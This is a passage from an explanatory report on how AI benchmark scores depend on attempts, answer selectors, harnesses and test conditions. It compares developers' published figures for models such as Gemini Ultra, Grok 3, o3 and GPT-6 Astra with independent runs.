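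Every model in the table solves at least 98% of the families when one success in 16 is enough. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between this score and family pass^4 a reliability gap, and conclude that the best models seldom lack the underlying ability. The single-prompt columns suggest a different explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its pass@4 and pass^4 are only 0.4 points apart, so it hardly varies between runs. It loses families mainly because of about a dozen prompts that it almost always gets wrong, so it resembles model A. Flash-Lite's two scores are 31 points apart, so it is much more like model B. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs and half from prompts that it sometimes solved.

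Because one failure in 16 is enough to fail a family, evaluation conditions affect this measure more than they affect pass@1. Raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 12 points to its pass@1 and 32 to its family pass^4. Kelly and colleagues also count refusals as failures, which lowered Opus 5.5's score by more than four points.

The benchmark probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed. People might not get a perfect score either. Individual testers answered 91% of the original prompts correctly, and Kelly and colleagues attribute all the misses to human error. Someone with a 91% chance of being right on each attempt would answer correctly 16 times in a row only about one time in five, assuming the attempts are independent.

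## Submitting one answer chosen from many attempts

Users seldom have an answer key, but they can still benefit from repeated attempts if a selector picks the answer to submit. A selector is anything that chooses an answer without seeing the key, such as a vote, a set of tests or a second model. Unlike a pass@k score, a score obtained with a selector is one that users should be able to roughly match on similar questions by making the same number of attempts and running the same selector.

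### How a selector picks an answer

The simplest way to choose an answer is a majority vote. The software runs the model several times, extracts the final answer from each response, groups equivalent answers (so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as one), and submits the most common answer. This works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not directly for programs or essays, because two attempts rarely produce the same text.

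Another option is to train a scoring model, also called a reward model, to predict how good a response is, and then submit the attempt it scores highest. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes AlphaCode 2, a system for programming contests that generates a very large number of programs, filters and clusters them, and then ranks them with a scoring model. It solved 43% of 77 contest problems, compared with 25% for the first AlphaCode, though it also used a better model to write the programs.

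For code, the selector can also run tests and discard every attempt that fails. These must be tests a user would also have, such as those already in the project or written by the model. If the selector used the benchmark's hidden tests, the result would be pass@k again.

Finally, a model can read several attempts and pick the best or combine them. Combining can produce a correct answer that none of the attempts contained. A selector that only picks can never score higher than pass@k on the same attempts, and a bad one can score lower than a single attempt.

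### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a model answers an item correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer in every other attempt. In a vote over five attempts, the correct answer wins if it comes up at least three times, which has the probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.6^{j}\,0.4^{5-j}=0.346+0.259+0.078\approx0.68.$$

The same calculation for an item with a 40% success rate gives 32%. Voting therefore makes the model's usual answer even more likely. With 65 votes, the two items would reach about 95% and 5%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, the model would score 50% with one vote, five votes or 65.

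Voting can still raise the score on an item the model gets right less than half the time, if its wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice. With five attempts, two correct answers are enough to win the vote. If only one attempt is correct, all five answers differ, and a random pick among them is right one time in five. The item's score rises from 40% to 71%.

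| Correct on a single attempt | Five votes, one competing wrong answer | Five votes, wrong answers all different |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 34% |
| 40% | 32% | 71% |
| 60% | 68% | 93% |

With enough votes, the winner is the model's most common answer, and the score settles at the share of items on which that answer is correct. The score can rise and then fall before it settles. Items the model usually gets right may improve within a few votes, while on items where a wrong answer is only slightly more common than the right one, the chance of a correct result falls slowly as votes are added.

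Voting works better on competition mathematics than on multiple choice because wrong attempts are less likely to agree on the same answer. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that the reasoning model o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring model chose among 1,000. On a 15-problem exam, those scores equal 11.1, 12.5 and 13.9 correct answers. The last step changed both the selection method and the number of attempts, but extra attempts add little once a vote's winner is stable, so the scoring model probably accounts for most of the final gain.

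### When the selector makes mistakes

Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program but also passes a wrong one with probability $f$. The software generates programs until one passes, then submits it. If each program is correct with probability $p$, the chance that the submitted one is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $f=0.1$, 81% of the programs that pass are correct. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so more attempts can't raise this share, even though pass@k approaches 100%. The model therefore can't match a stronger one that gets 85% on its first attempt. On a harder problem, with $p=0.05$, the share falls to 34%.

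Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated this limit on real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They selected programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of Python problems, and then graded those programs with much more thorough tests. The selected programs failed the thorough tests more often when they came from weaker models. Some models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

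They also asked how many attempts to make if a wrong program does damage. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests incurred a fixed penalty, and the model got zero if nothing passed. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Easy problems usually yield a correct program early, so later attempts mostly go to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was larger than one point, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

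These experiments used models from 2024 and tests written by people, and Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when a model writes the tests. The formula still applies to any selector that accepts or rejects attempts one at a time. Better tests raise the ceiling by lowering $f$, and a proof checker removes the ceiling because it accepts no wrong proofs.

Choosing an answer with a scoring model is also subject to the winner's curse, because the submitted answer is the one with the highest of many noisy scores. Every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to get the highest score. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that in unfavourable cases the loss grows with the square root of the number of attempts, up to a maximum. They also prove that if several wrong answers are much more common than the right one, majority voting can keep failing however many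 votes it gets, even when a perfect scoring model weights the votes.

The proposed remedy combines the two methods: it discards every answer that comes up too rarely, then uses the scoring model to choose among the rest. The reasoning is that the scoring model's training included few examples like the rare answers, so its scores for them are the least reliable.

The test of this method used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which made 500 attempts at each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Majority voting got 86.4% and the scoring model alone got 83.6%. The combination got between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the cutoff for discarding rare answers. The best cutoff beat majority voting by only five problems, and it was identified using the same problems that produced the score, so the advantage may be luck. The scoring model alone solved 14 fewer problems than majority voting, which is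 better evidence of a real difference. On the 2024 AIME, the scoring model's results also tended to get worse as the number of attempts rose from 100 to 2,000, while the combination's results held roughly steady from 200 upwards.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

In December 2023, Google presented its Gemini Ultra model as the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, scoring 90.0% to the experts' 89.8%. On its web page, Google listed the score next to GPT-4's 86.4% and noted that the earlier models had been evaluated with different prompting techniques. Gemini Ultra had answered each question 32 times, while GPT-4 had answered each question once, after five worked examples.

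Gemini Ultra's score didn't come from an ordinary vote either. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer 32 times, and if agreement passed a set threshold, the software submitted the most common answer. Otherwise it discarded all 32 and submitted the single answer the model considered most likely without any written reasoning. Google's technical report contains results for both models under several conditions, in percent:

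| Conditions | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Vote over 32 answers | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Vote over 32 answers, with the fallback | 90.0 | 87.3 |

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* calls the comparison of Gemini Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4% flawed, because the two numbers don't measure the same thing. The Decoder pointed out that Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 under only the more complex of the two methods in the technical report's main results, and that Google had not featured this prominently.

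Google has a reasonable defence. The technical report disclosed both methods, and Google had also run GPT-4 with 32 answers and the fallback. Gemini Ultra still led under those conditions, by 2.7 points instead of 3.6. Google chose the threshold on separate validation questions, and the procedure did not use the test's answer key. The 90.0% is therefore a valid score for Gemini Ultra with this procedure.

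The comparison still wasn't fully even, although both models had the same number of attempts. Google highlighted the method that gave Gemini Ultra its highest score, and the fallback added five points to Gemini Ultra's score and nothing to GPT-4's. With a plain vote over 32 answers, GPT-4 was ahead by 2.3 points. A team that worked as hard on a selection rule for GPT-4 might have found one that favoured that model.

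The technical report is less clear about GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Gemini Ultra scored 94.4% with a vote over 32 answers. The text describes the previous best score, 92%, as using the same technique, but the table lists it as GPT-4's score with five examples, written reasoning and no vote.

### Grok 3's shaded bars

xAI described the 64-answer vote behind Grok 3's 93.3% on the AIME as its "highest level of test-time compute", meaning computation spent when the model answers and not during training. In the charts, a shaded extension on top of each Grok bar showed the extra points. When an OpenAI employee objected, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that xAI was following OpenAI's own practice, according to Data Phoenix.

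He had a point, because OpenAI had used the same design for o1 five months earlier, with solid bars for single attempts and shading for a vote over 64 attempts. But OpenAI was comparing o1 with GPT-4o, another of its own models, while xAI put its shaded bars beside a rival's single-attempt score. On single attempts at the AIME, both Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini (82%) scored below o3-mini (high).

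DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini (high) on three tests besides AIME without the additional computation. So the models were competitive on single attempts, and the objection applies only to the AIME ranking.

Lambert also notes in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* that readers couldn't tell how much computation the models in the chart had used. Sixty-four attempts use about 64 times as much computation as one attempt of the same length. But if one model reasons for ten times as long as another before answering, even their single attempts use different amounts.

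### OpenAI o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a benchmark of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. *OpenAI o1 Results*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes o1's scores on it as modest, unlike its results in mathematics. In December 2024 the foundation tested an early version of o1's successor, o3, on 100 puzzles that OpenAI hadn't seen. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computation.

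The foundation estimated that the smaller configuration cost about $20 per puzzle, or $2,000 for the whole set. At the same rate, the larger one would have cost roughly $3,400 per puzzle, about 170 times as much, to raise the score from 76 to 88. The foundation later raised its estimates about tenfold, after OpenAI published prices for a comparable model.

Admirers could point to the smaller configuration, which stayed under the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and was far ahead of earlier models. Sceptics could point out that the foundation had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Both were right, because admirers were talking about what an AI system could do at all and sceptics about what it could do at a competitive price. The 87.5% score is evidence only of what a system could do regardless of price.

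### From parallel attempts to teams of agents

In 2025, developers also began using selectors for longer tasks. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, it published two scores for SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% for ordinary attempts and 70.3% with more computation. For the higher score, the model made several attempts at each repair, the software discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and a scoring model chose among the rest. The higher score covers only the 489 tasks that ran on Anthropic's systems. The ordinary score on those tasks was 63.7%, so the selector and extra attempts added 6.6 points, not 8. A similar method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 77.2% to 82.0% in September 2025.

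When OpenAI introduced BrowseComp in April 2025, it compared three ways to choose one answer from many attempts. The benchmark tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. OpenAI's Deep Research agent tried each question 64 times and stated its confidence in each answer. OpenAI then chose the most common answer, the winner of a vote weighted by confidence, or the single answer with the highest confidence. All three beat a single attempt by 15% to 25%, and choosing the most confident answer worked best. BrowseComp suits this approach because its answers are hard to find but easy to check, so an agent can often tell when it has found the right one.

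Some developers now sell the extra computation as a separate product. Scientific American reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 38.6% with tools. A version called Heavy, which runs several agents, scored 44.4%. The regular version cost $30 a month, and the package with Heavy cost $300.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July launch announcement for that family of models, introduces a setting called Ultra that coordinates four agents in parallel by default. The agents can divide up the work and combine their results, so Ultra isn't strictly a selector, but it raises the same question about how to compare scores. The announcement gives separate figures for the flagship model, Sol, with one agent and with Ultra:

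| Benchmark | Sol, one agent | Sol Ultra, four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

The gains are only two or three points, partly because Sol has little room left to improve on the first two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Ultra eliminates more than a quarter of the remaining failures.

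Publishing both columns lets readers compare models run in the same way. On BrowseComp, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88%, so Sol leads it even with one agent. The announcement's text, however, lists 92.2% on BrowseComp for "GPT-5.6 Sol" without saying there that this is the Ultra score. Sol is the model inside Ultra, so the sentence is defensible, but someone who uses Sol at an ordinary setting should expect about 90%.

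### Score against cost

As with Grok 3, critics can call these scores inflated because most people ask a question only once and the rival model may have had fewer attempts.

The main argument for reporting the score of a selected answer is that customers can buy systems that work this way. Ultra is available to subscribers, and OpenAI lets other developers build similar systems. If a company's software runs five attempts and votes before it shows an answer, the five-vote score reflects the performance its users get, and the first-attempt score understates it.

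One attempt also isn't a fixed amount of work. xAI describes Grok 3 as considering several approaches and checking its own solution within a single response. A rule that allowed only one attempt would permit this search but forbid the same search spread over several shorter responses. It would favour developers who had moved the search inside the model, even if the result cost more.

The number of attempts alone doesn't determine whether a score is legitimate. A score based on answers selected from many attempts is legitimate for the whole system, which includes the model, the attempts and the selector. It is misleading if a developer attributes it to the model alone or compares it with the score of a rival model that was given less computation.

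To deal with the second problem, the tester can compare score against cost. The tester runs each model at several settings, such as one, four and 16 attempts or low, medium and high reasoning effort, and plots the score against the total cost per item, including the cost of the selector. Suppose model A scores 70% for $1 per item and 76% for $5 with a vote, while model B scores 78% for $3 in a single attempt. B is then a better choice than A with a vote, because it scores higher for less money. But someone with only $1 to spend per item should still use A, so a single ranking can't show which model to choose at both budgets.

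Plots of accuracy against computation like this one can also show where extra attempts help and where they are wasted. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) compared ways for small models to match an ambiguous name, such as Mercury, with the right database entry. One method scored each candidate entry separately, and another used more computation to take a majority vote over ten reasoned answers. When the training data came from the same domain as the test, separate scoring gave the best result for the largest models tested, at 81.0%. In unfamiliar domains, the vote was clearly better.

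OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 replaces single scores with curves that show how results change with reasoning effort. The launch announcement also reports that OpenAI's Sol model comes within one point of Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, at roughly half the estimated cost. A ranking by score alone would leave out that difference in cost.

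The announcement's summary tables still mix scores from runs with different limits. On ExploitGym, where agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Sol scored 24.9% with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with six hours. The table lists Sol's six-hour score next to 15.1% for the older GPT-5.5, a score that the text says came from a two-hour limit. With two hours for both models, Sol's lead is about 10 points instead of 19.

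Cost is an imperfect measure too. Prices include profit margins and discounts, and they can change even when the model doesn't. OpenAI estimated its costs by simulation and warns that actual costs may vary substantially. Counting arithmetic operations, as Haffoudhi and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but outsiders can't do that for commercial models whose size is secret.

Running attempts in parallel multiplies the cost but not the waiting time, so time matters separately from cost. In OpenAI's charts, additional agents reach higher scores in less time but use more tokens in total. Ultra's time is measured on the agent that coordinates the others, while its cost includes the tokens of every agent. A customer who needs an answer within a minute may therefore prefer Ultra, while one with 10,000 documents to process overnight may get more correct answers from single attempts for the same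 money.

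## How published scores compare with independent runs

Most headline scores come from the model's developer, which also chooses the harness, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts. An independent tester can check how much those choices matter by running the same model under standard conditions. The two scores usually agree to within a few points on question-and-answer tests, but they can differ by more than 30 points on agent benchmarks. When they differ, the independent score is sometimes the misleading one.

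### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of eight companies, it included the best model it had tested itself. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third-party score that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
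| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score. Results beyond ±1.96 would have counted as significant, but none went beyond ±1. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare and found no evidence that developers had used majority voting to raise these scores.

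The test would have missed a small overstatement, though. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a difference had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count. Those standard errors are roughly what Miller's formula gives for 198 questions, so they mostly reflect chance in which questions the benchmark contains. That chance is irrelevant to this comparison because the published and independent runs used the same questions, and including it makes the test too lenient. The test is also weak evidence about voting, which helps less on multiple-choice questions than on competition mathematics and might have added only a point or two.

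Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that developers tend to report slightly higher scores.

*GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports a bigger gap. Google had published scores of 82.8% and 86.4% for two Gemini models, but the poster's own runs and those of the independent tester Artificial Analysis came out 3 to 4 points lower. The poster asked whether Google had used a different prompt, tools or best-of-n. Epoch AI's result was only 1.6 points below the 86.4%, so independent testers' results seem to differ from each other about as much as they differ from Google's. For a later model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation*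 (2026) partly answers the question by stating that, unless otherwise noted, the scores come from single attempts with no voting or parallel computation.

### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap is on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI created and keeps mostly unpublished. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of them, when no other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI's figure was based on 180 problems and Epoch AI's on 290, which gives standard errors of about 3 and 2 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

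Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness or more computation per problem, or that the difference might come from the problems, since OpenAI had used an earlier version of the benchmark. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version of o3 on its own puzzles, added that the o3 OpenAI released was a different model, tuned for chat and product use.

The change of problems can't fully explain the difference between the scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If the later set of 290 contained all 180 and o3 solved none of the added problems, it would still have scored nearly 16%. More computation probably also raised OpenAI's score, because the company had said in December that the 25% came from aggressive compute settings. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

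OpenAI's first number may well have been accurate for the system it tested. But people who expected the released o3 to solve a quarter of the problems were badly misled, because they couldn't buy that model or, probably, that much computation. The gap is now mostly of historical interest, since *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reports 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

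### What the harness adds

Testing an agent involves more decisions than testing a model on exam questions. The harness controls which tools the model has, what it sees of its earlier work, how long it may run, and whether it gets another try after a crash. Epoch AI found that switching only the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

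A newer comparison found a much larger difference. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the same model in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses the developer's own context-management features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and summarize the conversation when it gets too long (compaction).

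| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Developer's context features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The second harness was also cheaper at every effort level. At maximum effort, the whole test cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

OpenAI had already investigated the reason in July 2026, after its previous model did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised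 the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI argues that these settings match how people use its models in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that treats all companies alike, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games through it. It now publishes both results with labels. The harness accounts for the gap between Astra's two scores, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says, but the title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol got similar help and reached only 38%, so the 99.9% also required a better model.

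The comparison in OpenAI's launch table is harder to defend. It puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a score from before OpenAI changed the two settings. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness, but a reader who skips the footnote sees a gain of 92 points. In the standard harness, the gain is about 55 points. OpenAI also reports the highest score at any effort level, which introduces a small selection effect. When ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort levels with the developer's features, the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%.

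Limits on running time can matter just as much. On a set of 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, the same launch table lists Sol at 5.5% and Astra at 39.0%. Sol's runs were limited to 300 turns, and OpenAI calls its score an artifact of that limit. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%.

The form of the input can also affect scores. OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions about old US Treasury documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a score of 67.1% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, which received the documents as extracted text. Claude Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. It scored 57.9% when Databricks, which created the benchmark, gave it the documents as images.

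When testers use the same harness, agent scores agree about as well as GPQA scores do. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 42.0% for Claude Fable 5. The public leaderboard lists 51.8% and 44.5% for runs that also used Claude Code. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer, Steel.dev lists OpenAI's own score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and an independent score of 62.7% from Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark. Developers' agent scores seem reproducible, at least in these cases, and the large gaps arise when somebody changes the test.

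### Four launch tables in one week

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models with tables of benchmark scores, which *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, the companies reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

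Meta's score is the highest and Anthropic's is well behind, but the top three are indistinguishable because a score near 74% on 113 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points. Marie also points out that each company tested its own model under conditions it only partly disclosed, so the four scores don't come from one controlled experiment.

Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model, appears in all four companies' tables, so it can serve as a yardstick for how far their conditions differed. These are its scores in percent:

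| Company that published the table | DeepSWE | OSWorld 2.0 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | 75.4 | 26.9 |
| Google | 74.0 | 75.4 | – |
| OpenAI | 73.7 | 70.2 | 26.9 |
| Meta | 74.0 | 68.3 | 50.3 |

The Google figures are from Marie and from Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, and the Meta figures are from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page. The DeepSWE column is nearly constant because Google and Meta both took their competitors' scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

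Scores in the OSWorld 2.0 column vary because the tests differed. Anthropic used the benchmark's August release with later task fixes from its makers, plus fixes to the setup and grading scripts that Anthropic had reported to them. It warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those on earlier releases. Opus 5 scored 70.6% at its July launch, according to gmagazine, so the changes probably added about 5 points. OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work without internet access and took the Claude score from a run by the benchmark's makers. OpenAI notes in a footnote that this run used the official settings, not Anthropic's modified tasks and grading.

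Repairing a faulty grading script is legitimate, since an agent should get credit for a task it has completed. Anthropic also retested its older models under the new conditions, so the comparisons within its own table are fair. Comparing scores from different tables can be misleading, however. Astra scored 72.6% on OpenAI's subset, ahead of Opus 5's 70.2% on the same tasks, but it would appear to be behind if compared with the 75.4% Anthropic reported for Opus 5. Google copied that 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement, according to Marie.

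AutomationBench, which tests office workflows across many business apps, has the widest gap. Anthropic's 26.9% for Opus 5 comes from the official leaderboard, which uses private tasks. Meta's page lists 50.3% for the same model without specifying the task set or harness. Meta may have used different tasks or scoring, but apparently not just to favor its own model, Muse Spark 1.3. Its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is also far above Anthropic's (46.7% against 19.6%), and it reports 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3, slightly below Opus 5.

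Comparisons with Opus 5 suggest that Astra is better at office work than Muse Spark, even though Muse Spark's score of 49.6% is higher than the 41.4% OpenAI reports for Astra. Muse Spark is about level with Opus 5 in Meta's table, while Astra beats Opus 5 by more than 14 points in OpenAI's.

#### One row, several sources

Even a single row of a score table can combine results from several experiments. OpenAI's launch table includes Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks. Anthropic's system card lists both Anthropic's own results on this benchmark and the public leaderboard results, so readers can trace where OpenAI's figures for other models probably came from.

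| Model | Score in OpenAI's table | Matching source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.6% | OpenAI's own result |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | Anthropic's runs, 10 per task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | Public leaderboard, 3 runs per task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | Public leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4% | Public leaderboard, 3 runs per task |

Without the last column, the table would look like one experiment on five models. The order of the bottom two depends on the source. Fable 5 scored 24.7% in Anthropic's own runs, which would put it ahead of Sol. With standard errors of around 4 points, neither order is strong evidence of which model is better, but readers can't see this from the table because it has no error bars.

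Other companies assemble tables in the same way, and some explain how. In its notes on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind (2026) says it ran its own model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and took the other models' scores from the leaderboard, using only those from the benchmark's default harness. Mixing these sources should not distort the comparison much. For SWE-Bench Pro, it ran Gemini models in an internal version of Antigravity, its own harness, so a rival's score from another harness would be less comparable.

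Marie accepts the reuse of published scores but objects to comparing models tested under unequal conditions. A new model may get a fresh evaluation with the newest harness and the highest effort setting, while its competitors get older results from less favourable conditions. The effect resembles the "nerfing" of rival models that critics of machine-learning research complain about.

Retesting a competitor's models doesn't necessarily help, as HealthBench Professional shows. In this benchmark, a language model grades answers to doctors' requests, and the score includes a penalty for long answers. OpenAI retested three Claude models with GPT-5.4 as the grader, while Anthropic had used its own Claude Opus 4.8. All three scored 2.4 to 4.0 points lower in OpenAI's runs than in Anthropic's. OpenAI says it followed the benchmark's intended procedure. Whatever the cause, Astra, at 63.4%, leads Claude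 Fable 5 by 2.5 points using OpenAI's score for Fable, but by only 0.1 using Anthropic's.

The clearest case of a favorable test condition in these tables is on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark that fails any solution with changes outside the task's scope, even helpful ones. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 made fewer such changes when told to be brief, but published the score without that instruction, 63.6%. OpenAI told Astra in a message to avoid unrelated cleanup and excess test files, and reported 64.5%. OpenAI disclosed the message, says it wasn't optimized for the benchmark, and uses a similar one in Codex. But the message could easily account for Astra's 0.9-point lead.

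### When the independent score is too low

Independent testers usually reach a model through a programming interface (API). Anyone may host an open model, so testers can choose among many providers. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, and found that every model's scores differed between providers.

Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or truncated responses, or capped response length below the advertised maximum. The open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for this benchmark, and several providers didn't allow that many. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked them wrong if they still failed, to measure how much faulty service can lower a score. For its published scores, it normally makes sure that no such failures remain.

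The arithmetic is simple. If a model would answer a share $s$ of the questions correctly and the provider loses a share $e$ of the responses at random, the measured score is

$$s(1-e).$$

A model that would otherwise score 80% scores 76% if 5% of its responses are lost and marked wrong. This 4-point drop is as large as the gap the poster on Google's forum complained about, although nothing in the post suggests that lost responses were the cause.

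Lost attempts also affect agent leaderboards. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that involve many apps, Anthropic measured 79.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, while the public leaderboard listed 76.2%. In 11 of the leaderboard's 324 runs, the harness produced no record of any work, and the leaderboard counted those runs as failures. Excluding them raises its figure to about 78.9%, within a point of Anthropic's.

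Scores also depend on the type of API used. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that τ-bench scores differ by 23 percentage points between its own API implementation and the standard interface that most testing software supports. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. A tester who uses the same interface for every model may therefore unknowingly put some at a disadvantage.

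Developers sometimes fix faulty benchmark tests while outsiders run the original versions, which also makes the independent score lower. Meta fixed bugs in the tests for three SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated the first Muse Spark. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so these fixes can add at most 0.6 points to Meta's score.

These problems are worst for new models. Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Readers also most want an independent check during launch week. A low outside score that week is poor evidence that the developer exaggerated, unless the tester has looked through the failed responses.

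Testers commonly find such faults by adjusting their setup until it reproduces a known score. Epoch AI describes this as a laborious part of testing open models through third-party providers. It is sensible debugging, but it makes later agreement less informative. A tester who looks for faults only while the result is below the developer's figure, and stops once the two match, will tend to confirm that figure even if it is a little too high.

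## Which questions a heavily optimized score can answer

A developer and an outsider can report different scores for the same model and both be correct. Which score to use depends on the reader's question. A buyer may want to know which of two models is better, a patient may want to know what a chatbot will tell them today, and a safety tester may want to know what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. These questions call for different test conditions, so a score that suits one can be badly wrong for another.

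### Which of two models is better

The case for a controlled comparison is that a score depends on the evaluation conditions as well as the model. A gap between two models' scores therefore reflects the models alone only if the conditions favour neither. Using identical prompts meets this requirement only if the prompts suit both models equally well, and Sclar and colleagues found that they often don't.

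An invented example shows what can go wrong:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 64% |
| Model B | 66% | 72% |

Model A leads model B by 4 points when both use prompt 1, but B leads by 8 when both use prompt 2. If each model uses the prompt that suits it better, B leads by 2. Each comparison treats the models equally in some sense, but which model leads depends on the comparison.

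Identical prompts are unfair to models the prompt's writer didn't have in mind, because a template that a team wrote while working with model A will suit A better than other models, even if nobody intended that. However, anyone can check whether the tester really used identical prompts.

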